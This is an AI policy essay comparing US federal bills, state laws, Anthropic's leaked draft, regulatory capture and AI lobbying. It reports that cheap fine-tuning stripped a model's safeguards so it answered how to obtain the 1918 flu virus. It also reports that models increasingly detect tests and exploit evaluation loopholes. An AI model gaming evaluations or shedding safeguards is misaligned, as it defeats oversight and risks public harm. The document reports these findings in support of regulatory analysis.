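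If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend it for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, and then for renewable periods of 90 days. The developer could demand a hearing, but until the secretary issued a final order, courts could hear only constitutional claims against the first suspension.

The preemption clause is much narrower than the one in June. It forbids any state law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers handle them, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office lists the clause's targets as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315. This is close to the one-to-one exchange Bullock had asked for.

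A state hiring-bias law would survive. Even a duty to check a hiring model's training data for bias falls outside the three areas, because it is unrelated to catastrophe. Two passages in the bill could still help a company challenge such a law. One confirms that states may regulate the use of AI through civil rights law "provided that no substantive obligations are imposed on developers" for training or releasing a model. A vendor could argue that this implies a wider ban on such obligations. But the passage is better read as an exception to the bill's ban, and an exception cannot forbid more than the ban itself does.

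The clause on incident reporting is also loosely worded. It covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", and its definition of a developer has no minimum size. Colorado's 2024 act required companies to tell the attorney general when they discovered that a tool had discriminated. If a state imposed that duty again, a vendor might call the discovery a safety incident and claim that federal law overrides it. The bill's examples, such as stolen model weights and loss of control, make this argument weak, and Congress could rule it out by adding the word "catastrophic" to the clause.

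Unlike the June override, this one has no end date, so states would lose the power to improve on the federal rules in those three areas unless Congress changed the law.

The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by early September. The June draft is still a discussion draft, and its other parts would need separate bills.

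### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October *Politico* published a confidential bill that Anthropic's representatives had been showing to members of Congress. *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that in June the company had urged Congress not to block state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risk. The company was already making its support for an override conditional on rules about catastrophic risk, but not on rules about bias.

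Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control, according to *Politico*'s reporting as described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Independent evaluators would periodically examine developers and their models, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

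The numbers are almost the same as in the FRONTIER Act. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the two texts differ in who could act on them.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate the largest developers | Organisations that the Commerce Department licenses | Evaluators that certify themselves |
| Who can stop a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if the department petitions it |
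| How the court decides | It can overturn a final order only if the order is arbitrary or unlawful | It decides every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators |
| Who can set stricter standards later | The department, within limits | Congress |

If an evaluator found that a new model could help an amateur make a pathogen, the FRONTIER Act would let the secretary suspend the model within days and defend the decision afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would first have to persuade a judge, who would have to consider how a ban would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

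Bullock objected that the self-certified evaluators would compete to offer developers the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, argued that a law overriding many state safety laws should at least let federal rules evolve. Hashim also found some improvements over the FRONTIER Act, including better provisions on company security and on AI that automates AI research.

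Hashim describes the draft's override of state law as mostly similar to the FRONTIER Act's. The draft would end state laws on frontier AI such as SB 53, with exceptions for child safety and other subjects. It would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks this would make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. A hiring-bias law would probably survive, because it does not govern frontier AI in this sense. That is less certain than under the FRONTIER Act, since Anthropic itself conceded that its preemption language was "not precise enough".

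Anthropic's spokesperson said the draft contained the proposals in the company's Advanced AI Framework, which it had been advocating since June, and called them "sensible policies". After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, promised to revise the override and suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other problems. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, also reported the planned revision. The draft is a company's proposal, which a member of Congress would have to introduce before either house could vote on it.

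| State rule on hiring software | June draft | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ban on job discrimination | Survives | Survives | Probably survives |
| Employers publish results by group | Survives | Survives | Probably survives |
| Vendors check training data for bias | Probably blocked for three years | Probably survives | Probably survives |

A trade between preventing extinction and preventing bias was therefore a real possibility in June, but it had mostly disappeared by July. The sponsors removed it by naming the state laws they wanted to replace, without weakening the duties on the largest developers. Congress can apparently override state catastrophic-risk laws without touching bias rules, so if a future bill ends both, its drafters will have chosen to do so.

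### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, while these bills were pending, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI, so the accord's name does not limit it to extinction or other extreme risks.

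On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

None of these reported commitments concerns discrimination. The standards could still cover it, but this administration has stopped enforcing disparate impact in housing and credit, so it is unlikely to ask auditors to check AI models for disparate impact. The accord is voluntary, so it cannot override state law, but it could weaken the case for the FRONTIER Act if legislators decide that companies with auditors do not need a statute.

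### Whether the leaked draft is capture

Critics of Anthropic, including David Sacks in 2025, usually accuse it of regulatory capture through rules that shut out competitors. The leaked draft is evidence against that charge. It lets evaluators certify themselves and makes a ban depend on a judge, and a company trying to shut out competitors would have little reason to want either provision. The complaint in October was about a different form of capture, in which the rules are weakened.

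The evidence of influence is unusually good because Anthropic confirmed that it wrote the text, while most accusations of regulatory capture in AI policy rely on interviews or guesses about who benefits. The influence took the form of direct advocacy, with Anthropic's representatives taking the draft to members of Congress. The confidentiality fits the pattern Wei and colleagues reported, in which firms support regulation in public but want less of it in private. Anthropic responds that the draft repeats its public framework. Anyone can check this by comparing the two, particularly on self-certified evaluators and instructions to judges.

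But there is no outcome yet. Congress has not adopted the draft, so at most this is an attempt at capture.

Whether the draft would be against the public interest depends on the alternative. It would protect the public less than the FRONTIER Act, which shows what legislators were willing to propose. Compared with having no federal law, the draft would add evaluators and reporting but remove state powers, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that is a good trade.

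Anthropic also had a respectable reason to want judges involved. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to stop it from giving foreigners access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing the model from everyone. Bullock takes no side on whether the decision was wise, but criticises the government for acting without due process. Under the FRONTIER Act, a hostile secretary could still suspend a model for weeks before any ordinary court review. After this experience, a company might sincerely think that a judge should decide first, and that rule would protect its competitors too.

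Fear of an arbitrary government explains the court petition, but not why evaluators should certify themselves or why the judge should be told to weigh only the harms of a ban. Licensed evaluators would even help a wrongly accused company, because a court would have more reason to trust a report in the company's favour. The provisions on self-certification and the judge's instructions are the best evidence for attempted capture by weakening, and Anthropic's promised revision will show whether it wants to keep them.

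## Proposals that try to serve both aims

The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have traded state laws, including some on bias, for federal rules on catastrophic risk. Several scholars think legislators can avoid such trades, because people who worry about extinction and people who worry about discrimination often want the same measures. According to *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023), both camps want strong regulation and impact assessments, think technology companies rarely take responsibility seriously, and fear that design flaws built in now will be hard to remove later. The camps disagree mainly about how likely AI is to escape human control, and about whether to protect the greatest number of people or to help the worst-off first.

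### Agreeing on a measure but not on the reason

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) propose that the two camps make "incompletely theorized agreements", a term from constitutional law. In such an agreement, two groups set aside a dispute about principles because they are unlikely to settle it soon and a practical problem is urgent. They agree on a specific measure, each for its own reasons. Stix and Maas cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as one success of this method.

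They also draw on the history of other technologies. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missiles in the 1950s and 1960s kept to a few concrete goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled publicly in 2003 and missed a chance to interest politicians in developing the technology responsibly. A few selected cases can't show that unity caused the success, but they make the idea plausible.

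Groups with different priorities have already agreed on some AI policies. In 2023 the signatories of the pause letter and Gebru and colleagues both wanted watermarks on synthetic media, though they agreed on little else. In 2026 labour unions, consumer groups and some safety groups opposed the June draft's override of state law. They did not have to decide which harm was worse to do this, although agreeing on what a bill should contain is harder.

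Stix and Maas suggest four areas for agreement: norms for publishing risky research, military AI, disinformation, and opaque systems that shape people's behaviour. Hiring bias is not among them, although they propose joint research on whether publicly naming biased or unsafe products makes companies fix them. They admit that such agreements can break down as AI changes, and can cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. Careless drafting may also produce a principle, such as "responsible AI", that is too vague to require anything.

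Müller and Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions, raise a more serious objection in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They think the two camps could learn from each other, but not while one of them ranks extinction categorically above present harms. Anyone who multiplies even a small risk of extinction by endless future generations will get a number that outweighs any present harm, such as the harm to rejected job applicants.

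This does not describe everyone who worries about extinction, since some count only people alive today, but it does identify where an agreement is likely to fail. Suppose both camps win a law that gives public auditors access to AI models and funds 100 audits a year. One camp then wants all 100 to test for weapons and the other wants all 100 to test for discrimination, a dispute that their agreement on access does not settle. They could write a minimum of 40 audits for each purpose into the law, and they should do so before the vote, when each camp still needs the other's support.

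### Rules at every stage

In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professors Arbel, Tokson and Lin want governments to regulate AI as a technology, as well as its particular uses. Regulators would oversee how a system is designed, trained, tested, released and later adjusted. A developer might need approval before building a new system or putting one to a new use. Depending on the system, the developer would have to show that it is safe, that it does not discriminate, or both. The three professors summarised their argument in a shorter essay, *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2024).

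A regulator who tests an AI model only at release can miss dangers introduced later, as an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology illustrates. Participants asked a language model from Meta, which had cost an estimated $5 million to train, how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus in order to release it. The model refused, but it answered after the researchers spent about $200 on further training that removed its safeguards.

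A hiring model can change in the same way. A vendor's tool might treat men and women alike when an auditor tests it, then favour men after an employer retrains it on past decisions that favoured them. Tokson and colleagues cite Amazon's hiring algorithm, which marked women down because it had learned from the company's records of mostly male hires.

The three professors also expect each concern to help the other politically. Fear of catastrophe could win support for broad rules from people who care little about discrimination, and legislators could later extend an early law on bias. The professors see little reason to think work on one kind of harm will impede work on the other. The June draft provided such a reason two years later, though the narrower FRONTIER Act shows that careful drafting can avoid the conflict.

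The main weakness of their plan is its breadth. A start-up that trains a résumé scorer on one computer might need approval just as a frontier developer would. If a review costs $300,000, it adds 0.2% to a $150 million training run but takes 30% of a start-up's $1 million budget. The start-up might give up and leave the market to established vendors, who would gain whether or not they had lobbied for the rule. Arbel and colleagues say a licensing system can let low-risk, valuable uses through, but someone has to decide which uses qualify, and companies will lobby over that decision.

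*Law Proofing the Future* rejects the whole approach and argues that "the law must not chase" technology. This is reasonable for hiring, where older discrimination law already applies to software. It is less convincing for a model that could help someone make a virus, because punishing the attacker afterwards comes too late.

### Theories that link the two harms

Most accounts of extinction from AI describe a single decisive event, such as a superintelligent system taking control. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts this with an "accumulative" risk, in which smaller harms gradually weaken society's ability to recover until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

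In Kasirzadeh's example, set in 2040, fake images and personalised propaganda have ruined public debate. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and governments use AI to watch people and profile them in discriminatory ways. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, people no longer believe official information, governments cannot coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

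Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, make a similar argument about existing AI. A risk factor raises the chance of a catastrophe, or weakens the response to one, without being a catastrophe itself. For instance, social media algorithms that spread false claims about vaccines could make a future pandemic deadlier. They also count corporate lobbying as a risk factor, because it can stop governments from passing laws against large dangers. If they are right, regulatory capture can raise the risk of extinction.

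A simple product shows what these theories could mean for bias rules:

chance of collapse = chance of a severe shock × chance that society fails to recover

Suppose the two chances are 5% and 2%, so the chance of collapse is 0.1%. If bias rules preserve enough trust to lower the 2% to 1.99%, the chance of collapse falls by five in a million. If a collapse would kill 8 billion people, the rules save 40,000 expected lives. A supporter of bias rules could therefore use the same arithmetic as people who worry about extinction. But these figures are invented, and it is unclear whether biased hiring affects how well a society recovers from a shock.

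Hiring bias plays a small part in these theories. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen map seven kinds of causal link, among them arms races, surveillance and the emissions from training large models, but none begins with discrimination in hiring. Kasirzadeh includes discriminatory profiling but grants that not every social harm could contribute to extinction. Müller and Spielkamp sketch a more direct route, in which human rights violations erode democracy and leave governments unable to cooperate against existential threats. They call this route plausible but do not measure it.

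An obvious objection to the accumulative theory is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. This explains how a shock could spread, but not why recovery would be impossible, and the world did recover from the worst of that pandemic.

Even if the theory is correct, it is a poor basis for a bias law. If researchers found that biased hiring had no effect on humanity's survival, employers would still be wronging the applicants they rejected because of race or sex. The argument is more useful for persuading a legislator who cares only about catastrophe to consider present harms too.

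### Separate rules and separate agencies

The last approach is to stop looking for a common framework. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, count more than 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which almost 150 became law. They complain that the media call all of them "AI legislation", whether they concern deepfakes, biased decisions or rogue systems. An official who checks hiring software needs to know statistics and employment law. An official who tests whether a model can help make a virus needs biologists, secure computers and probably a security clearance.

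California already regulates AI bias and catastrophic risk separately. Its Civil Rights Council regulates automated hiring, while SB 53 covers frontier developers. This separation also protects each set of rules from opponents of the other, whereas a president could revoke both parts of Executive Order 14110 at once.

International experts have moved in the same direction. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after Britain's 2023 summit, covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, and a footnote explains that this excludes bias. The report still covers loss of control and some social harms, including effects on jobs and human autonomy. It is meant to complement other assessments that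 cover fairness and human rights, including the work of a new United Nations scientific panel.

This weakens one of CDT's objections to the EU's draft Code of Practice, because that objection relied on the report's broader first edition. Since February 2026 the report has been closer to the Code.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July 2026, has a broader scope. Its chapter on risk assessment lists "downstream impact assessment" beside "loss-of-control risk assessment". Downstream impacts can include discrimination, but they also include much else, and a list of research priorities does not oblige companies to do anything.

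Separation can leave gaps, which Kasirzadeh calls "the risk fragmentation problem". A gap opened in the EU when lawmakers postponed the bias rules that the Code's drafters could have relied on. Leaving a harm to another body protects people only if that body has staff, money and rules in force. A legislature could let an agency leave out a harm only while another agency is enforcing rules against it.

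Kasirzadeh suggests combining the two approaches. A central authority would oversee the most advanced AI, as inspectors oversee nuclear technology, while separate bodies would monitor smaller harms in their own sectors and share their data. The shared data could reveal a bias that one general-purpose model introduced into many hiring tools.

### Five tools and two models

Whether one law can serve both aims depends partly on whether the same regulatory tools work for both the hiring tool from the New York example, whose impact ratio for women was 0.60, and a general-purpose model that might help an amateur make a deadly virus.

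| Tool | Biased hiring model | Model that could help make a virus |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Compares selection rates in past records | Experts try to obtain dangerous help, including after removing the safeguards |
| Incident report | Regular figures on the gap between groups | A warning within hours or days of a theft or a dangerous answer |
| Whistleblower protection | A vendor's engineer reveals a bad result | A developer's employee reveals a skipped test |
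| Liability | Rejected applicants can win compensation | The threat of damages may encourage care, but no company could pay for a pandemic |
| Licensing | Approval for thousands of small tools | Approval for a few very large models |

An auditor can check the hiring model with good records and simple arithmetic. An auditor of the second model has no past attacks to count and must rely on tests, which are becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A simple résumé scorer can't do either, although its vendor can supply flattering data. The two audits therefore need different tests, but the same legal rules can apply to both: a right of access to the model, a ban on conflicts of interest, and penalties for misleading the auditor.

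The two audits also need different rules on publication. Job applicants benefit from seeing the ratio of 0.60, but publishing the questions that produced useful advice about viruses would help attackers most. Arbel and colleagues recommend a mix of openness and secrecy. One precedent is ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register of medical studies. Another is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which analyses sensitive information without disclosing it widely. For the dangerous model, the public could learn who did the audit, which dangers it covered and whether the model passed, while only the regulator saw the details.

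Secrecy makes regulatory capture harder to detect because outsiders cannot check a sealed test, whereas any journalist can recalculate a published impact ratio. A second reviewer with access to the sealed file, chosen by neither the developer nor the first auditor, would therefore be more valuable in the virus case than in hiring.

A 72-hour reporting deadline makes sense when someone steals a model, but bias in a hiring model can take many decisions to detect. If the model has selected 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the gap could easily be chance. Once it has selected 100 of 200 men and 45 of 150 women, chance is a very unlikely explanation, but no single decision was the incident to report. Quarterly reports of selection rates would suit hiring better.

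Europe may have the better law for more sudden events. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* notes that OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, and contrasts this with assessments that American state laws may be ill-equipped for such events.

Both regimes could share reports of training accidents. In an early experiment at OpenAI, a programming error reversed the sign of a model's reward while the researchers were asleep, and the model learned to produce the sexually explicit text that human raters had marked down. Arbel and colleagues think regulators should treat this as a major accident. The same error in a hiring model's bias correction would widen the gap between men and women instead of closing it.

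Whistleblower protection best serves both aims, because in both cases an employee may know what the company has hidden. When an employer in New York City paid for a bias audit and then withheld it, a protected employee could have told the city. SB 53 protects workers at frontier developers who report catastrophic dangers, and a legislature could extend that protection to reports of unlawful discrimination by adding one clause. The reporting channels should differ, however, because a worker can safely take evidence of bias to a newspaper but should take instructions for making a virus only to a secure office. Arbel and colleagues suggest a mechanism for reporting unsafe AI research, and cite the World Health Organization's proposal for confidential reports about gene editing.

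Liability works much better for the hiring model. Let p be the probability of a harm, D the damage and W the most that the company could pay:

expected payment = p × the smaller of D and W

Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of contributing to a pandemic that costs $1 trillion, and its developer could pay at most $100 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer's expected payment is only $100 million. A company that cared only about money would spend at most $100 million on precautions that are worth up to $1 billion to the public. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, but insurers can run out of money too. A hiring vendor can usually pay in full because the sums are far smaller, as in iTutorGroup's settlement.

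Arbel and colleagues point out that lawsuits can also serve as an early warning, because courts can often act long before legislatures. They suggest that judges sometimes examine evidence about the second model in private, because court filings could reveal how it works.

Licensing is better suited to preventing extinction than to preventing bias, and the difference is larger than for other measures. Few companies can train a model that might pose an extinction risk, and nobody can recall it once its weights are public, so a check before release may be the only one that matters. Hiring tools are numerous and often cheap to build, and an employer can stop using a biased one. A law that serves both aims could therefore require licences for a few large models and audits for many small ones, and protect all whistleblowers equally.

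### Designs that make capture harder

Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding, more transparency, more technical expertise in government and civil society, better access for civil society, and procedural safeguards. Governments have tried several of these, most only partially.

Auditors may lose clients by being strict, and public funding addresses this problem. If eight large developers each paid $5 million a year into a public fund, the state would have $40 million to hire auditors and assign them to developers. An auditor who failed a developer would then lose no income. New York City's audit law does not work this way. A California bill, AB 1, would have the state assign evaluators to the largest developers.

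Public funding does not guarantee good work, however. Taxpayers fund both New York City's enforcement department and the State Comptroller, but the Comptroller's staff found far more possible problems in the same bias audits, probably because they looked harder and had no enforcement record to defend. Politicians can also underfund a public auditor, which is a reason to set the companies' fee in statute rather than in the annual budget.

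Open records of meetings would help settle disputes about capture, such as who proposed New York City's narrow definition or who took discrimination off the EU Code's compulsory list. Officials could publish minutes and every proposed change, along with who proposed it. Of the records tried so far, New York City's published comments were more useful than Colorado's lobbying register, because Groves and colleagues could compare companies' requests with the final rule.

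Companies can still lobby officials over dinner, and a strict rule on minutes may push more conversations there. But the need to keep details about viruses secret doesn't justify closed meetings, because officials can remove technical details from the minutes and still reveal which company asked for a weaker test.

Civil society groups have already taken part in several rule-making processes, with limited results. They commented on the EU's Code and on New York City's audit rules, but the Code's drafters still made it optional to assess the risk of discrimination, and New York kept its narrow definition. The groups would have more influence if they had a vote or if officials had to answer their objections in writing. They would also need money, because a small charity can't send an expert to every meeting.

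Deciding who counts as civil society is difficult. Bengio and colleagues list 30 civil society reviewers and 18 from industry, but one of the 30, NASSCOM, represents India's technology companies. Charities also have funders with priorities. Müller and Spielkamp object that a fellowship run by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later helped lead the Senate's work on AI policy. A law meant to serve both aims should therefore reserve seats for people who work on discrimination and for people who work on catastrophic risk.

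Review dates follow from Stix and Maas's view that their agreements are stopgaps. But each review gives lobbyists a chance to defeat the rule, especially if it expires unless legislators vote to renew it. If opponents have a 20% chance of blocking each renewal, the rule has a 51% chance of surviving three (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A review that leaves the rule in force unless the legislature changes it gives opponents less of an advantage.

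A first review two years after enforcement begins would give legislators some evidence of how the duties work in practice. The United States already requires an assessment of global catastrophic risks every ten years, which is far too slow for AI. Colorado and the EU reopened their bias rules too early, before any company had to comply, so legislators had no such evidence.

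## Whether capture objections are applied evenly

Critics of catastrophic-risk rules mostly describe regulatory capture as large developers seeking strict rules to shut out competitors. Critics who see capture in bias rules mostly say that companies have made the rules too weak, and many opponents of bias rules never mention capture. Part of this difference is justified, because the companies involved wanted different things, but part is a double standard.

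### Who alleges what

Most commentators on AI policy use "regulatory capture" only for capture by exclusion, as Wei and colleagues point out. Marc Andreessen, Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng all meant exclusion in 2023. So did David Sacks in October 2025, when he blamed Anthropic for the wave of state AI regulation, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Most state AI bills are not about catastrophic risk, so Sacks was also attacking bias rules, though the company he accused had campaigned for something else. Another technology investor, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, defended Anthropic, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

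People who attack bias rules directly tend to raise objections other than regulatory capture. President Trump called such rules ideological, xAI argued that Colorado's act violated free speech, and trade associations complained about costs. Anthropic faced both kinds of complaint at once. 404 Media covered Sacks's accusation of regulatory capture in an article about the company's promise to the administration that its AI was not "woke".

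When critics do allege capture of bias rules, they usually mean that industry has weakened the rules. The Record reported that bills in at least six states contained slightly changed versions of a line from a template by Workday, which sells human resources software. The line appears to limit a bill to tools that someone has specifically developed and marketed, or modified, to be "the controlling factor" in a consequential decision. Advocates for workers objected that no company would admit to using a tool that way unless independent auditors could check. An employer that gives a tool's score and an interview equal weight could say that neither was controlling. Workday also had a direct interest in the outcome because it was defending a lawsuit, which it called meritless, alleging that its screening tools discriminated.

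A few writers apply the charge to both kinds of rule. *Law Proofing the Future* applies it to calls to regulate safety, fairness and privacy, and Joanna Bryson alleged both weakening and exclusion in 2023. Birhane and colleagues quote Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates lobbying in Brussels, as saying technology companies "reduced safety obligations, sidelined human rights and anti-discrimination concerns". By this account, companies undermined both kinds of rule, although "safety obligations" in European law cover much more than catastrophes.

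It is harder to find anyone who says large firms captured a bias rule to exclude small ones. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade associations that opposed Colorado's 2024 act came close when they warned that small businesses would suffer. But they objected to the cost of the rules and did not accuse large firms of arranging them.

Workday would have been the obvious company to accuse of regulatory capture. Pluribus News described it as a "key corporate backer" of AB 2930, California's 2024 bias bill, until amendments led it to change its position from "endorse" to "support if amended". That August, Laufer (2024), a policy manager at Workday, told state legislators that the company processed nearly one in four US job applications and described its existing responsible AI programme, which covered fairness, record keeping and monitoring. A former congressional staffer told Wei and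 colleagues that large companies may want their existing practices written into law so that they avoid new costs while competitors have to catch up. Workday's support for AB 2930 fits that description about as well as Anthropic's support for SB 53 does.

### What Birhane and colleagues counted

Birhane and colleagues looked for capture in 100 news articles. They listed 27 mechanisms, from lobbying and bribery to "playing victim", and sorted them into five categories. They picked 25 articles at random from a collection that experts had compiled. The other 75 came from Reuters and dated from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, around the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Two team members labelled each article separately, then agreed on the final labels, which identified 249 instances of capture.

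In 49 of the articles they also found arguments that, in their view, tried to justify capture. They grouped these into 11 narratives:

- regulation stifles innovation (16 articles)
- rules are red tape (15)
- the national interest is at stake, for example in an "AI race"
- competitiveness matters more than oversight (12)
- existing rules are unclear or inconsistent (7)
- innovation should come first and regulation later
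- regulation limits freedoms and rights
- lawmakers misunderstand the technology
- society needs AI too much for the law to hinder it
- AI can make government more efficient
- industry can regulate itself

Extinction is not on the list, though the annotators could have recorded it. They described narratives in their own words, and one of the periods included Britain's 2023 summit, where most of the round tables on risk were about dangers related to extinction. This is some evidence against the idea that companies rely mainly on fear of extinction to influence AI policy.

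But nearly all the narratives are reasons to have fewer rules, and the 27 mechanisms don't include asking for strict rules to shut out competitors. A developer that warned of extinction and asked for licences might have been labelled "hyping technologies" or "lobbying", or not labelled at all. The study is therefore much better suited to finding capture that weakens rules than capture that shuts out competitors.

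The figure of 249 is also based on uncertain labels. Before discussion, the two annotators had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles, with at least one in common for another 44 and none in common for the remaining 35. The choice of articles mattered too, since the annotators found lobbying in 40% of the experts' articles but in only 3% of those from Reuters.

Birhane and colleagues say they do not measure how much capture occurs. The capture mechanisms they report most often include disregarding existing laws, but a company that breaks a privacy law has not necessarily captured a regulator. They also do not separate bias rules from catastrophic-risk rules, so their counts cannot show which kind of rule companies influence more.

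### Lobbying and election money

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, the most of any large technology company, as Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. In the first half of the year, Anthropic, which asks for more regulation, spent $3.53 million, more than the $2.22 million spent by OpenAI, which usually asks for less, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which relays figures from the *Financial Times*. These totals don't separate out spending on extinction rules or bias rules, and the companies also lobbied on other subjects, such as data centres.

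Election spending is easier to connect to a position. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. According to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections. Most of the money came from two rival networks.

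Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state AI laws. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. NOTUS (2026) also lists the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway and the AI search company Perplexity as donors. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, July 2026) described the group's aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them.

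Public First wants stronger safeguards. In February, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to a related nonprofit, which opposes freezing state laws "without adequate federal safeguards", according to WYSU (2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending its money on elections, and that Dario Amodei personally gave the network $1 million. The restriction may make little difference if the nonprofit can use Anthropic's money for its other work and other donations for elections. Outsiders can't easily check this because such nonprofits don't have to name their donors, as Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) notes of a similar group tied to Leading the Future. Meta funds its own super PACs.

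The networks' biggest fight was over a catastrophic-risk rule. In the June primary for a House seat in New York City, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge puts the combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, which is still about two-fifths of everything the two networks spent on primaries. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

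Neither network seems to have made discrimination a main issue. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes Public First's nonprofit as focused on safety and transparency. Leading the Future could still damage bias rules more than catastrophic-risk rules, because a broad override of state law would affect many more bias rules.

The spending produced few visible victories. Leading the Future's largest outlay in a competitive general election was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Win rates are a poor measure of influence, however. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that the cryptocurrency network Fairshake, whose methods the AI groups copied, claimed a success rate of about 92%, but its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites and only 10 of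 the 18 competitive ones.

A super PAC can also influence legislators who merely fear becoming its next target. In 2023 Horowitz announced donations against opponents of advanced technology, and one expert told Wei and colleagues that many officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. Few of the experts considered donations an important channel of influence then, but they would probably rate donations higher today.

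Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) adds up more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups. The total shows how much money is available, but it includes money from donors who were paying to defeat each other's candidates, so the full amount can't be counted as pressure for either weak or strict rules.

### The cases side by side

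The table applies the same four questions to the main laws, bills and executive actions from 2023 to 2026.

| Case and kind of rule | What was the outcome? | Who pushed for it? | Through which channel? | Was it against the public interest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing plan in the US Senate, 2023 (catastrophic risk) | No law | OpenAI asked for licences | Public testimony | Unresolved |
| New York City's hiring audits (bias) | A narrow definition | Vendors and large employers, according to unnamed interviewees | Lobbying and comments | Probably |
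| EU AI Act, duties on models (both) | Risk duties for the largest models only; no compulsory bias check | OpenAI, Mistral and three governments wanted lighter duties | A white paper and access to officials | Plausibly, for the bias check |
| EU Code of Practice (both) | Discrimination taken off the compulsory list | Unknown | Drafting process | Disputed |
| EU omnibus (bias) | A delay of 16 months or more | More than forty European firms | Open letter and consultations | Plausibly, for impact assessments |
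| Colorado's 2024 act (bias) | Main duties repealed | Trade associations and xAI | Letters, lobbying and a lawsuit | Plausibly, for large companies' assessments |
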